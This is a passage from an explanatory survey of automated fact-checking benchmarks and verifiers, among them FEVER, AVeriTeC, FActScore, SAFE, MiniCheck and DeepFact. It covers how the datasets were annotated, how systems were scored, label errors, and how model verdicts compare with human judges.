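In a separate stage, annotators labelled every claim as supported, refuted or "not enough information". They knew which page a claim was about but did not see the sentence it was based on, so they had to find the evidence themselves. For supported and refuted claims, they also recorded the sentences they used as evidence. About one claim in six required combining several sentences. For example, confirming that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA requires one page that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's population rank.

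Five annotators labelled the same 7,506 claims, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For another 1% of the claims, expert annotators without a time limit searched all of Wikipedia for every usable sentence. Compared with the experts' lists, the ordinary annotators' evidence had a precision of 95% (the share of their chosen sentences that were valid) and a recall of 72% (the share of valid sentences they found). Many of the sentences they missed weren't needed to judge the claim. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences, most of them about individual films, when one would do. The omissions still affect scoring, because a program gets no credit for finding a valid sentence that the annotators missed.

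### When annotators must answer "not enough information"

Thorne and colleagues told annotators to choose "not enough information" for the claim "Shakira is Canadian" when the evidence was Wikipedia's description of her as a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships. A sentence reporting that Canada had denied her citizenship would refute the claim. Similarly, a page that introduces someone as an actor does not refute the claim that the person is a lawyer. But a person has only one birthplace, so evidence for one town refutes a claim about another.

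Annotators therefore had to decide which properties exclude each other, and they did not always do so consistently. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, mention a claim that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film. The recorded evidence calls it science fiction, and the official label is "refuted". The language model they tested answered "not enough information", which counted as an error. There is a good case for that answer under the reasoning of the Shakira rule, since a film can belong to both genres.

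### The baseline and its two scores

Thorne and colleagues also built a simple program to show how hard the task was. It worked in three steps:

1. **Document retrieval.** The program ranked Wikipedia pages by the words and word pairs they shared with the claim, giving rare words more weight, and kept the top five.
2. **Sentence selection.** It ranked the sentences on those pages in a similar way and kept five.
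3. **Entailment.** A small neural network read the claim and the five sentences and chose one of the three labels.

The program labelled 50.91% of the test claims correctly. Its score fell to 31.87% when a "supported" or "refuted" verdict counted only if the program had also found a complete set of the recorded evidence. A program that always answered "not enough information" would have scored 33.33%, because that label needs no evidence and each label made up a third of the test set.

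Most of the trouble came from the search. On the development set, the top five pages contained complete evidence for 55% of the claims that needed it, and the five selected sentences did so for 44%. When the researchers supplied the annotators' sentences instead, the entailment step labelled 81% of claims correctly. The 19-point gap between the two test scores consists of claims that the program labelled correctly without finding complete recorded evidence. Some were lucky guesses, but in others the program may have found good evidence that the annotators had missed. It had found new evidence in 22% of a sample of 961 predictions that failed the stricter test.

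Later systems closed most of the gap. In the competition described in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), 23 teams ran their programs on the same hidden claims. The winner, from the University of North Carolina, chose the right label for 68.21% of them and scored 64.21% when evidence was also required. Volunteers then examined the evidence that the programs had submitted for 618 claims and found 87 claims labelled "not enough information" that Wikipedia did settle. The organizers had favored claims that many programs got wrong, so the error rate in the whole collection is probably lower. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2020) gives 86.74 as the highest score by then, but this comes from a separate evaluation and may not be comparable with the competition's results.

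### From Wikipedia to science and the web

FEVER's claims are artificial, and all its evidence comes from one encyclopedia. SciFact, released in 2020, moved the task to biomedical research. It contains 1,409 expert-written claims and 5,183 abstracts of scientific papers, according to *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026). A search that matches words can miss an abstract that uses "suppresses" where the claim uses "inhibits". Some pairs of claims and abstracts also require expert judgment, such as deciding whether a protein that "modulates" inflammation "regulates" it.

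AVeriTeC (2023) uses claims that people made in public. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that the dataset has 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organizations. Annotators recorded evidence from the web as questions and answers, using only pages published before the claim. A fourth verdict, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", covers claims such as the American politician Morgan Griffith's that the USA had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. Emissions were lower in 2017 than in 2007, but carbon dioxide emissions rose again in 2018.

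In *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025), a second annotator checked that the evidence was sufficient by choosing a verdict from only the claim and the question-answer pairs. If this verdict differed from the first annotator's, two more people repeated the process, and if those two also disagreed, the organizers dropped the claim. This gives cleaner labels, but it probably also removes some of the hardest claims.

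In the AVeriTeC competitions, a verdict earns a point only if the evidence is good enough, and the quality of evidence is hard to measure. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the first competition, which scored retrieved evidence by comparing its wording with that of the annotators' evidence. But the wording can differ when both support the same verdict. For example, a program might show that South Africans drink a lot by giving the country's rank in Africa, while the annotators had recorded liters per person. The scores agreed poorly with human ratings. For 2025, Akhtar and colleagues had a language model split the annotators' evidence into atomic facts and count how many the program's evidence supported, a method they adapted from FActScore.

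The new measure changed the order of the teams. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), the winning team's paper, lists both scores for the top five. The winner scored 0.33 on the new measure and 0.41 on the old one, which would have put it fourth of the five. The team with the best score on the old measure, 0.49, came fifth on the new one. The winning score also reflects tight limits on the programs, which had to use models with public weights, run on a single graphics processor and take no more than a minute per claim on average.

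The 2026 competition used claims that combine text and images. In *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) report that the winning team, HUMANE, scored 54.55% and the organizers' baseline scored 11.36%. The claims and rules had changed, so these scores don't show progress over 2025. HUMANE earned no points on claims labelled "not enough evidence", but only about 21 of the 352 claims had that label. Scoring evidence automatically also remained a problem. The automatic score had a correlation of 0.31 with human ratings of how fully the evidence covered the annotators' evidence, compared with 0.50 between two human raters.

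### The same models on four collections

Most teams develop and test a system on a single collection. In August 2026, Usmanova and colleagues published a comparison of nine models on four collections: AVeriTeC, SciFact, ClimateFEVER (claims about climate, checked against Wikipedia) and ClimateCheck (social media posts about climate, checked against 394,269 scientific abstracts). Three of the models were random guessing and two logistic regressions, simple classifiers that learn how strongly each word in a claim points to each verdict. The researchers also trained two small language models, DistilRoBERTa and Longformer, on each collection, and tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 without further training. The other two models were AIC CTU, the 2025 winner, and SANCTUARY, another leading entry.

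The table gives macro-F1 scores in percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each verdict, so rare verdicts count as much as common ones.

| Model | Sees evidence | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | No | 23.3 | 33.2 | 32.8 | 21.8 |
| Logistic regression (TF-IDF word weights) | No | 37.1 | 39.6 | 59.5 | 36.8 |
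| Logistic regression (BM25 word weights) | No | 32.1 | 42.3 | 56.9 | 38.6 |
| DistilRoBERTa | No | 37.4 | 42.5 | 60.5 | 32.3 |
| Longformer | No | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 29.2 |
| Llama 8B | No | 28.6 | 38.6 | 46.5 | 30.1 |
| Llama 70B | No | 43.4 | 39.3 | 44.8 | 17.5 |
| Llama 8B | Yes | 39.5 | 41.1 | 28.1 | 36.3 |
| Llama 70B | Yes | 43.2 | 44.9 | 32.0 | 34.7 |
| SANCTUARY | Yes | 48.2 | 70.0 | 31.4 | 38.9 |
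| AIC CTU | Yes | 37.1 | 48.2 | 28.7 | 33.6 |

SANCTUARY is the best model on three collections, but on ClimateCheck it does slightly worse than random guessing. The ranking also depends on the measure. On AVeriTeC, SANCTUARY reaches the right verdict more often than AIC CTU (71% against 61%), but AIC CTU leads by 0.54 to 0.22 on the score that requires adequate evidence. On the same score, SANCTUARY gets 0.46 on ClimateCheck and AIC CTU gets 0. Usmanova and colleagues suspect that AIC CTU's search method does not scale to the number of abstracts in ClimateCheck.

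Usmanova and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from differences of less than about five points in the table. Two Claude models reviewed 40 of the errors, and both classed 38% of them as mistakes in the official label or as debatable. The models agreed only moderately with each other, and nobody reports checking their judgments against a human expert's, but the advice is still reasonable.

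To measure how much poor search reduces accuracy, they gave the two Llama models the annotators' evidence in place of the retrieved documents. Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points. The gain was largest on ClimateFEVER, where a claim often needs several passages, and mostly smallest on ClimateCheck. They conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. For AVeriTeC, the gain may overstate the benefit of a better search engine. An annotator's answer can contain the fact-checker's conclusion, as Pavlíček and colleagues point out, and a search of ordinary web pages would not supply that conclusion.

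### Clues in the wording of claims

On ClimateCheck, every trained model given only the claim scored higher than every model also given evidence. Logistic regression, with no knowledge of the climate and no access to the abstracts, can score 59.5 only if the wording of a post is a good predictor of its label. For instance, if posts that call warming a "hoax" are usually labelled "refuted", a program can learn to reject posts containing that word without checking anything, and it would then accept the same falsehood in sober language.

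Such clues exist in all four collections. The word-weight classifier that did better on ClimateCheck beat random guessing by 26.7 points there, 15.0 on ClimateFEVER, 13.7 on AVeriTeC and 6.5 on SciFact. A system's score should therefore be compared with that of a claim-only model, not with chance. By this standard SciFact is the most informative of the four, and SANCTUARY's 70.0 there is good evidence that it uses the abstracts. While making FEVER, Thorne and colleagues found that annotators asked to negate a claim tended just to add "not". A verifier could have learned to treat that word as a sign of falsehood, so the researchers redesigned the annotation form to discourage the habit.

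The claim-only winners on ClimateCheck had trained on its own claims, while the evidence-based systems had not, so the result does not show that evidence is useless. In a fairer test, which compared the same Llama model with and without retrieved evidence, the evidence lowered accuracy by 24 points for the small model and 19 for the large one. The search found only about 6% of the relevant abstracts in its first five results, so the models were mostly reading irrelevant material. On AVeriTeC, retrieved evidence raised accuracy by 22 points for the small model and 7 for the large one.

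Claim-only results for large models are harder to interpret, because such models also use facts learned in training. Usmanova and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a sample of 63 AVeriTeC claims. It labelled 81% correctly from the claim alone, 38% with retrieved evidence and 87% with the annotators' evidence. To reach 81%, the model probably combined clues in the wording with information it had learned about the events, and perhaps from the published fact-checks. The drop to 38% may be partly due to the prompt, which told the model to answer "not enough information" if the evidence was insufficient. A verifier that gives this answer when the retrieved pages are irrelevant is working correctly, even though the answer is scored as wrong against the official label.

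### What labelled collections can and cannot test

Because FEVER and AVeriTeC record the evidence as well as the verdict, researchers can trace an error to the step that caused it. Pavlíček and colleagues did this for 293 claims from FEVER, its adversarial sequel FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC, using a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. They first let the model search small stores that held only annotated evidence. It received the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, but got 62 of the 228 wrong, including 56 for which it had the complete evidence.

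Some of these errors had little to do with understanding. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions. The model found the right sentence and concluded that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported" as its verdict. An automatic rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no passage backed it. On AVeriTeC, rules of this kind reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100.

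When the model had to search all of Wikipedia, its accuracy on FEVER fell from 81% to 62%. Missing evidence explains little of this drop, since correct verdicts on claims that Wikipedia can confirm or refute fell only from 57 to 56. On the 34 claims labelled "not enough information", correct verdicts fell from 24 to 6. Wikipedia has pages on the subjects of these claims, and the model treated related information as decisive. Better retrieval would not fix this error, so the bottleneck that Usmanova and colleagues identify is not the only one. On AVeriTeC, where accuracy fell from 65% to 36%, the model rarely received all the pages that the annotators had cited.

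These collections are much less informative about checking long generated answers. Their claims are ready to check, so they cannot be used to detect errors in splitting an answer into claims or rewriting those claims. FEVER's claims average about nine words, and the researchers excluded vague ones such as "Sons of Anarchy premiered", which a poor splitter routinely produces. The annotated evidence is also unusually clean. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) criticizes FEVER, SciFact and AVeriTeC for not testing verification with degraded evidence, although AVeriTeC's document store includes distracting pages.

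The mix of verdicts differs too. In AVeriTeC's 2025 test set, 72% of the claims are refuted, because fact-checkers mostly write about claims they suspect are false. In Song and colleagues' sample of claims from generated text, the evidence contradicted only 3%. A program that always answered "refuted" would therefore be right about most claims in the first set and almost none in the second.

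## Automatic checkers compared with human judges

Researchers test how well a checker handles a language model's own prose by having people check the same text and comparing the verdicts. The comparison's value depends on how often the people are right, which recent studies have also tested.

### The human scores behind FActScore

For the biographies described earlier, Min and colleagues hired freelancers who listed fact-checking among their skills, gave them a two-hour qualification test and paid them $15 to $25 an hour. One group corrected a list of atomic claims that InstructGPT had drafted. A second group looked up each claim in Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The work cost $4 per biography. The table gives the share of claims that received each label, counting only the biographies each system actually wrote, and how often two annotators agreed on a label.

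| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported (the FActScore) | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Not supported | 43.4% | 32.1% | 12.2% |
| Irrelevant | 14.1% | 9.7% | 16.3% |
| Agreement between annotators | 96% | 90% | 88% |

The annotators marked irrelevant claims for removal, but the published scores are consistent only if those claims stay in the total and count against the system. Some irrelevant claims depend on an earlier mistake. For example, once a biography has credited the singer Ylona Garcia with a part in the wrong television series, the claim that it is a television series no longer matters. Others concern the wrong subject, as when an answer about a John Estes described the actor William Estes. A quarter of PerplexityAI's biographies contained sentences that were irrelevant in this second way, compared with about 1% for the other two systems, because PerplexityAI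 often copied search results that had little to do with the question. Without the irrelevant claims, the three scores would be 49%, 65% and 85%. PerplexityAI's score surprised Min and colleagues because a system with a search engine could have copied Wikipedia, but much of the shortfall came from off-topic material.

All three systems did worse on obscure people and on facts late in a biography. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least known. PerplexityAI's fell by half, even though it could look people up.

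Min and colleagues examined 30 PerplexityAI claims that annotators had marked as unsupported. Besides the contradictions and missing facts described earlier, they found one irrelevant claim and five opinions, often copied from Wikipedia as if they were facts, such as a critic's praise of the actor Chadwick Boseman. The annotators had marked another three claims as unsupported by mistake. For example, they rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul* because it does not appear on Arbore's page, although it does appear on the newspaper's page.

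Annotators' mistakes also explain about a fifth of the disagreements between two freelancers. Min and colleagues attribute about 70% to debatable claims. For instance, Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer has "inventor" in its title, but its text says that Alexander Graham Bell invented the metal detector decades before Fischer's patent. Boseman produced one music video, which may or may not make him a producer. Using biographies was supposed to avoid debatable claims, so such claims are probably more common in other kinds of text.

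### How close the automatic scores came

Min and colleagues wanted to score 6,500 more biographies, which would have cost $26,000 with human annotators. So they tested two language models as verifiers: ChatGPT and Inst-LLaMA, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Each model judged claims first without retrieved text, then with passages from Wikipedia. In a third setup, the model again had the passages, but a claim also had to pass the word-prediction test described earlier.

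The table shows how far each verifier's average score was from the human score, in percentage points, and its F1 at spotting unsupported claims. The columns name the system that wrote the biographies.

| Verifier | Error: InstructGPT | Error: ChatGPT | Error: PerplexityAI | F1: InstructGPT | F1: ChatGPT | F1: PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 7.5 | 8.3 | 21.5 | 52.2 | 45.0 | 25.7 |
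| Inst-LLaMA, from memory | 7.1 | 7.8 | 34.7 | 61.2 | 52.2 | 31.4 |
| Inst-LLaMA, passages | 14.1 | 17.1 | 0.1 | 78.7 | 61.9 | 51.1 |
| Inst-LLaMA, passages and word test | 1.4 | 0.4 | 9.9 | 83.2 | 70.5 | 53.3 |
| ChatGPT, from memory | 39.6 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 40.0 | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| ChatGPT, passages | 5.1 | 6.8 | 0.8 | 87.5 | 80.2 | 65.8 |
| ChatGPT, passages and word test | 5.2 | 4.7 | 8.7 | 86.6 | 77.8 | 60.8 |

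Retrieval clearly helps with checking individual claims, more than doubling ChatGPT's F1 on all three systems. The error in the average score is a much less reliable measure of how well a checker judges claims. For two of the three systems, Inst-LLaMA came closer to the human score from memory than with passages. Random guessing also came closer than Inst-LLaMA with passages, because it gives every system 50%, which is near the human scores of 42.5% and 58.3%.

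Min and colleagues report an error of less than 2%, but only when the best verifier is chosen for each system, and a user without human scores would not know which one that is. They advise running both of the leading versions and reporting the correlation between their results, which was 0.99 across 12 models and a set of human-written biographies. This suggests that the ranking is reliable, although two verifiers with the same bias would also correlate well.

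ChatGPT made fewer mistakes on single claims than Inst-LLaMA with the word test, but it overestimated the scores of InstructGPT and ChatGPT because it mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims. Inst-LLaMA's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancelled out. The published figures are enough to estimate how many wrong verdicts each verifier made per 100 claims from ChatGPT's biographies.

| Verifier | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Total wrong | Error in the score |
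|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inst-LLaMA, passages and word test | 12 | 12 | 24 | 0.4 points |
| ChatGPT, passages | 11 | 4 | 15 | 6.8 points |

These errors cancel only at a certain mix of true and false claims. At the same error rates, a text with 90% supported claims would score about 74% with Inst-LLaMA and 86% with ChatGPT. This effect begins to show in PerplexityAI's biographies, which were the most accurate. Inst-LLaMA's score for them was 9.9 points too low, while ChatGPT's was within a point. ChatGPT is therefore the better choice for correcting individual sentences or scoring more accurate models.

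Missing evidence was the main cause of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts. In 21 of 30 cases that Min and colleagues examined, the retrieved passages neither confirmed nor contradicted the claim. Checking that an actor did not appear in a film, for example, may require the whole page. In five more cases, other passages distracted the model. Misreading the right passage was the sole cause of only one error.

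### Was SAFE "superhuman"?

SAFE's developers argued that a language model with a search engine could outperform human raters. SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims, according to Maginative's *Google DeepMind's New Research Shows LLMs Can Outperform Humans in Fact-Checking*. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*. DailyAI reports that SAFE ran on GPT-3.5-turbo and cost a twentieth as much as the annotators.

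The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that "superhuman" seemed to mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker", not better than a real fact-checker, and compared it to calling the chess software of 1985 superhuman. He wrote this after "a quick read", in a post that ForkLog reproduces, and could not find out much about the annotators. Song and colleagues note that the developers evaluated SAFE only on FActScore's biographies, so the annotators were probably the freelancers used by Min and colleagues. Those freelancers had some experience and had passed a test, which made them more qualified than "crowd worker" suggests, though they were not a professional fact-checking team.

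A bigger problem is that the freelancers could use only Wikipedia, while SAFE searched the whole web. A freelancer who followed the instructions had to reject a true claim if it was missing from Wikipedia. If SAFE accepted that claim, anyone who later settled the disagreement by looking for the truth would side with SAFE. When Min and colleagues searched the web for 30 ChatGPT claims about obscure people that Wikipedia did not support, they found support for three, including the title of a memoir by the campaigner Hibo Wardere.

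Carelessness was probably not the main cause of the freelancers' errors. If SAFE was right in 76% of disagreements, and the two disagreed on 28% of claims, the freelancers were wrong on at least 21% of all claims. Two people making independent mistakes at that rate would agree only 67% of the time, but the freelancers agreed with each other 88% to 96% of the time. A second freelancer must therefore have been likely to make most of the same "mistakes". A shared rule to rely on Wikipedia could explain this, but so could claims that are hard for everyone.

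Agreement of 72% is not very high either, since calling every claim supported would have matched the freelancers about 59% of the time. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues mentioned earlier, SAFE accepted about two thirds of the unsupported claims.

Language models did less well in a comparison with professional fact-checkers. Researchers from Stanford and other institutions asked 15 models to predict PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 political claims. The models struggled, though curated evidence helped (Stanford Cyber Policy Center, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*). This task was harder than SAFE's, with six possible labels from "True" to "Pants on Fire", so the result does not refute the one on biographies. But SAFE's developers used the word "superhuman" without comparing SAFE with professionals. Their result supports the narrower conclusion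 that SAFE was much cheaper than trained freelancers and usually right when it disagreed with people who had less evidence.

### Giving people and programs the same evidence

For the 320 claims described earlier, Song and colleagues gave their annotators the same search results that VeriScore had retrieved, so people and programs judged the same evidence. The test therefore measures only the final verdict, not whether the search found the right pages. All three annotators judged 50 of the claims. They were unanimous on 41, and two of the three agreed on another seven. They disagreed when someone misread a name, when a claim was long, when the evidence was indirect, or when a small difference in wording (such as "can" and "could") might matter. Of the four language models tested as verifiers, GPT-4o matched the annotators best. A version of Llama 3 8B that the researchers trained on GPT-4o's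 verdicts reached an F1 of 0.84.

The annotators strongly preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's, and all three chose the same list for 99 of 120 texts. But they were told to pick the list with the most verifiable and the least unverifiable content, which is what Song and colleagues designed VeriScore to produce, whereas SAFE is instructed to extract every claim. The comparison therefore shows that VeriScore works as its designers intended, but it provides little evidence of which checker's scores are more accurate.

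Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, asked whether a verifier needs a large model. Their best model had 770 million parameters, and they trained it on 35,000 examples, of which 14,000 were synthetic. The hard part was making examples that require a verifier to combine several sentences. In one method, GPT-4 took each fact in a claim and wrote two sentences that support it only when read together. It then wrote a document containing all these sentences, which supports the claim, and a second document that leaves one out and usually doesn't support the claim. The other method was to take a real document, write a claim summarizing part of it, and delete sentences one at a time to see when the document no longer supported the claim.

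Tang and colleagues built a test set from ten collections of sentences, mostly machine-written, that people had judged against documents. According to one summary, experts disagree with airlines that say weather and labor problems are beyond their control. The summary is partly wrong because the expert in the original interview accepts the excuse about weather and rejects only the one about labor.

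The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a verifier accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. MiniCheck scored 74.7% and GPT-4 75.3%, so both disagreed with the human labels about a quarter of the time. Checking all of the claims, about 13,000, cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. On ExpertQA, a collection of answers to specialists' questions, both models scored 59%, not far above guessing, so either the verifiers were poor at this material or some of the labels were wrong.

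### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for bad labels in 1,749 examples from 14 collections, including those that Tang and colleagues had used. Checking every example by hand would have taken too long, so they used language models to choose which ones to review:

1. Four models judged every example. In 40% of cases, at least one of them disagreed with the human label.
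2. Other model calls examined the reasoning behind these verdicts and kept an example only if the reasoning was complete, coherent and sound. This left 344 examples.
3. Two of the researchers reviewed each remaining example, which took about four minutes. At first they agreed on only 52% of them, so they went back over 171 cases to remove their own mistakes.

The researchers concluded that, when a model contradicted a human label and gave a plausible argument, the label was wrong in 117 cases, the answer was ambiguous in 159, and the model was clearly wrong in only 68, about a fifth of the total. Most of the corrections changed "unsupported" to "supported". In one collection of news summaries, the number of unsupported examples fell from 47 to 21 after the researchers corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous cases.

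The ambiguous cases often depended on how much outside knowledge a reader may use when interpreting the document. One summary used "Red Devils" where the article had "United". A football fan knows that both names refer to Manchester United, but an annotator who doesn't might reject the sentence. Other cases involved rounding, such as whether a document that gives 1000.3 supports a claim of 1000.

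Cleaning up the data changed the ranking of verifiers. Before the cleanup, a larger, 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck ranked second of nine models with a macro-F1 of 73.4, ahead of OpenAI's o1 with 72.7. Afterward, o1 was second with 85.4 and MiniCheck fifth with 81.2. MiniCheck was weakest on claims that required several steps of reasoning. On CoverBench, which includes financial tables, it scored 59.3, compared with 75.1 for o1 when the prompt included worked examples.

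Part of this change may come from how Seo and colleagues chose examples to review. Their ranking excluded the four models that had flagged the examples, but two of the four were OpenAI models and may make similar judgments to o1. If MiniCheck would have challenged a label but none of the four models did, the label stayed the same. The selection also helps to explain some very low scores on the ambiguous examples, where o1 scored only 9.4. Each of these examples was selected because a strong model had rejected its label, so other strong models were likely to reject it too.

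The wrong and ambiguous examples made up 16% of the total, but Seo and colleagues warn against applying this figure to the original collections. They had already discarded about 42% of the statements as unclear, balanced the labels, and left most of the remaining examples unreviewed.

### Specialists and hidden test claims

None of these studies had an answer key independent of both the annotators and the models. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues built one in *DeepFact* (March 2026) to test specialists on research reports, the long surveys of scientific literature that some AI systems now write. A single claim in such a report can take hours to check.

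The specialists were PhD students recruited from fields such as public health and control theory, each with at least one first-author paper in their area. Each specialist wrote six research questions, and three AI research systems wrote reports answering them. The specialist then picked the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The test set has 15 reports, which suggests there were only five specialists. The specialists checked about 40 claims per report, chosen because they were important to the argument or likely to be wrong.

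Among the 621 claims in the test set, Huang and colleagues hid 143 whose correct verdict they knew. For 23 of these, they took narrow claims with a citation and confirmed that the cited source supported them. The other 120 were real sentences from the reports that they had changed to make false. This requires much less expertise than ordinary checking, since they only had to confirm that the change had introduced an error. They modelled the errors on ones that AI systems had made in a pilot study:

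- **Errors in collecting sources.** One altered sentence swapped two papers on antibiotic resistance in soil, so that each got credit for the other's finding.
- **Errors in analysis.** "About one per 1,000 bacterial cells" became one in 300.
- **Errors in generalizing.** A study had found that persistence was among the factors linked to listening scores in language learners. In the altered version it was the primary factor.

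The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that their full payment depended on them, but they labelled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Labelling every hidden claim unsupported would have scored 84%, because 120 were planted errors and only 23 were true. The specialists caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors, depending on how many of the true claims they judged correctly.

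The study shows that specialists miss many subtle errors, which matters a great deal if their labels are used as the answer key for testing verifiers. It does not show that specialists are wrong about 40% of the claims in a report. Huang and colleagues found that 27% of the unaltered claims in the test set were unsupported. A reader who accepted every true claim and caught 53% of the false ones would be right on 87% of a set like that.

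### Auditing an agent's arguments

Huang and colleagues then had the specialists settle disputes instead of labelling claims, in a procedure they call Audit-then-Score. An AI agent checks every claim in the set. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it submits the verdict with evidence and reasons. An auditor changes the label only if the agent's case is stronger than the case for the current label. The agent is then scored against the revised labels.

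The specialists audited SmolAgents, a general-purpose research agent, and then two versions of DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own verifier, the first running on GPT-4.1 and the second on GPT-5. They did not know how good the agents were. The specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

The table shows what happened to the hidden claims in the first audit.

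| Specialist alone | Agent | Specialist after the audit | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |

The agent alone was right on about 73% of the claims, so the specialists and the agent did better together than either did separately. When the specialists had been right and the agent wrong, they kept their verdict in more than four out of five cases, so they were not just deferring to the agent. But when both had been wrong, the audit never helped, because their matching verdicts left the auditor no disagreement to resolve.

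No control group simply checked the claims a second time, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attention. The three audits together took 34.5% of the specialists' time, compared with 65.5% for the first, unaided round, partly because the number of claims that needed work fell from 621 to 182.

### DeepFact-Eval's lead over SAFE

DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report to understand a claim, plans several searches and summarizes the documents it finds. It then searches each document for answers to detailed follow-up questions, since a summary may omit a condition that decides the verdict. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches for more. Running on GPT-4.1, it agreed with the final labels on 83.4% of the test claims, compared with 69.1% for the best of the other research agents, 55.9% for SAFE and 52.5% for VeriScore.

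SAFE and VeriScore did worse here than a program that accepts everything, which would have scored about 60%. SAFE accepted only 41% of the supported sentences. Huang and colleagues attribute the poor results to the checkers' reliance on search snippets, since the support for a scientific claim is often spread across a paper.

The scoring rule also contributed to SAFE's low score. DeepFact-Eval gives one verdict per sentence, but SAFE gives one per atomic claim, and Huang and colleagues counted a sentence as unsupported if SAFE rejected any part of it. If SAFE accepted 80% of true atomic claims and its errors were independent, a true sentence containing four claims would pass 41% of the time. Huang and colleagues also counted SAFE as wrong whenever it labelled every part of a sentence irrelevant. SAFE's developers built it to give an average score over many claims, but this test required a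 correct verdict on each sentence.

DeepFact-Eval had a further advantage because two of its versions were used in revising the labels. The specialists considered its arguments for changing labels but never saw any from SAFE, so some of DeepFact-Eval's lead may come from labels they changed because of its arguments. This can't explain the whole lead, because the answers to the hidden claims were fixed in advance and no other checker beat DeepFact-Eval on those claims. DeepFact-Eval is also expensive, at $1.16 per claim. Checking ten related claims together reduces the cost to $0.21 per claim, but it also lowers accuracy to 76.3%.

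On older collections, many of DeepFact-Eval's apparent errors came from doubtful labels. Its verdicts contradicted 90 of 200 labels in ExpertQA, the collection on which MiniCheck and GPT-4 had scored 59%. Specialists re-examined 30 of the disputed claims without seeing the labels or DeepFact-Eval's verdicts, and agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28. ExpertQA labelled as correct a claim that an in-memory database does not save data to disk, although many do. Labels like this one may partly explain the low scores of MiniCheck and GPT-4 on ExpertQA, though their task was to judge whether given documents supported a claim, not whether it was true.

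DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 29 of 188 SciFact labels. For 12 of these, the abstract cited in SciFact did not justify the label. Huang and colleagues count all 12 in DeepFact-Eval's favor and raise its estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%. This is generous, because a badly justified label can still be correct.

### What agreement means when people make mistakes

If a checker agrees with a share *A* of human labels, and a share *e* of those labels is wrong, then with two possible verdicts its true accuracy can be anything from *A* − *e* to *A* + *e*. Accuracy is lowest if the checker repeats every human mistake and highest if it is right wherever the people are wrong. When 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect checker agrees with 90% of them, and a checker that repeats every human mistake but is otherwise right agrees with 100%. A checker with 85% agreement is between 75% and 95% accurate,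 so one with 80% agreement could be more accurate.

High agreement between annotators does not narrow this range much, because they can make the same mistakes. The freelancers who checked SAFE's biographies agreed with each other far more often than they agreed with the later rulings. Wrong labels also matter more as verifiers improve. A few bad labels hardly affect the score of a verifier that is wrong on 40% of claims, but they could account for most of the apparent errors of one that is wrong on 5%.

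The usual remedy is to re-examine the cases in which the checker and the people disagree, as SAFE's developers, Seo and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues all did. This is efficient, but it can only raise the checker's measured accuracy, since every correction turns an apparent error into a success. If the checker and the people made the same mistake, the checker's answer still counts as correct. Seo and colleagues left such cases alone because a preliminary check suggested that they were rare. But in the first DeepFact audit, the specialist and the agent were both wrong on 11.2% of the hidden claims, which could be detected only with the answer key. Re-examining a random sample of the agreements as well would show how common shared mistakes are on ordinary claims, which have no answer key.

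## Experiments that change how the text is split

Most checkers split a text before judging it, on the assumption that short claims are easier to judge than long ones. Researchers have tested this assumption by changing how the text is split while keeping the rest of the process the same as much as possible. Some measured how the score changed, and others measured whether the verdicts became more accurate.

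### Six ways to split the same biographies

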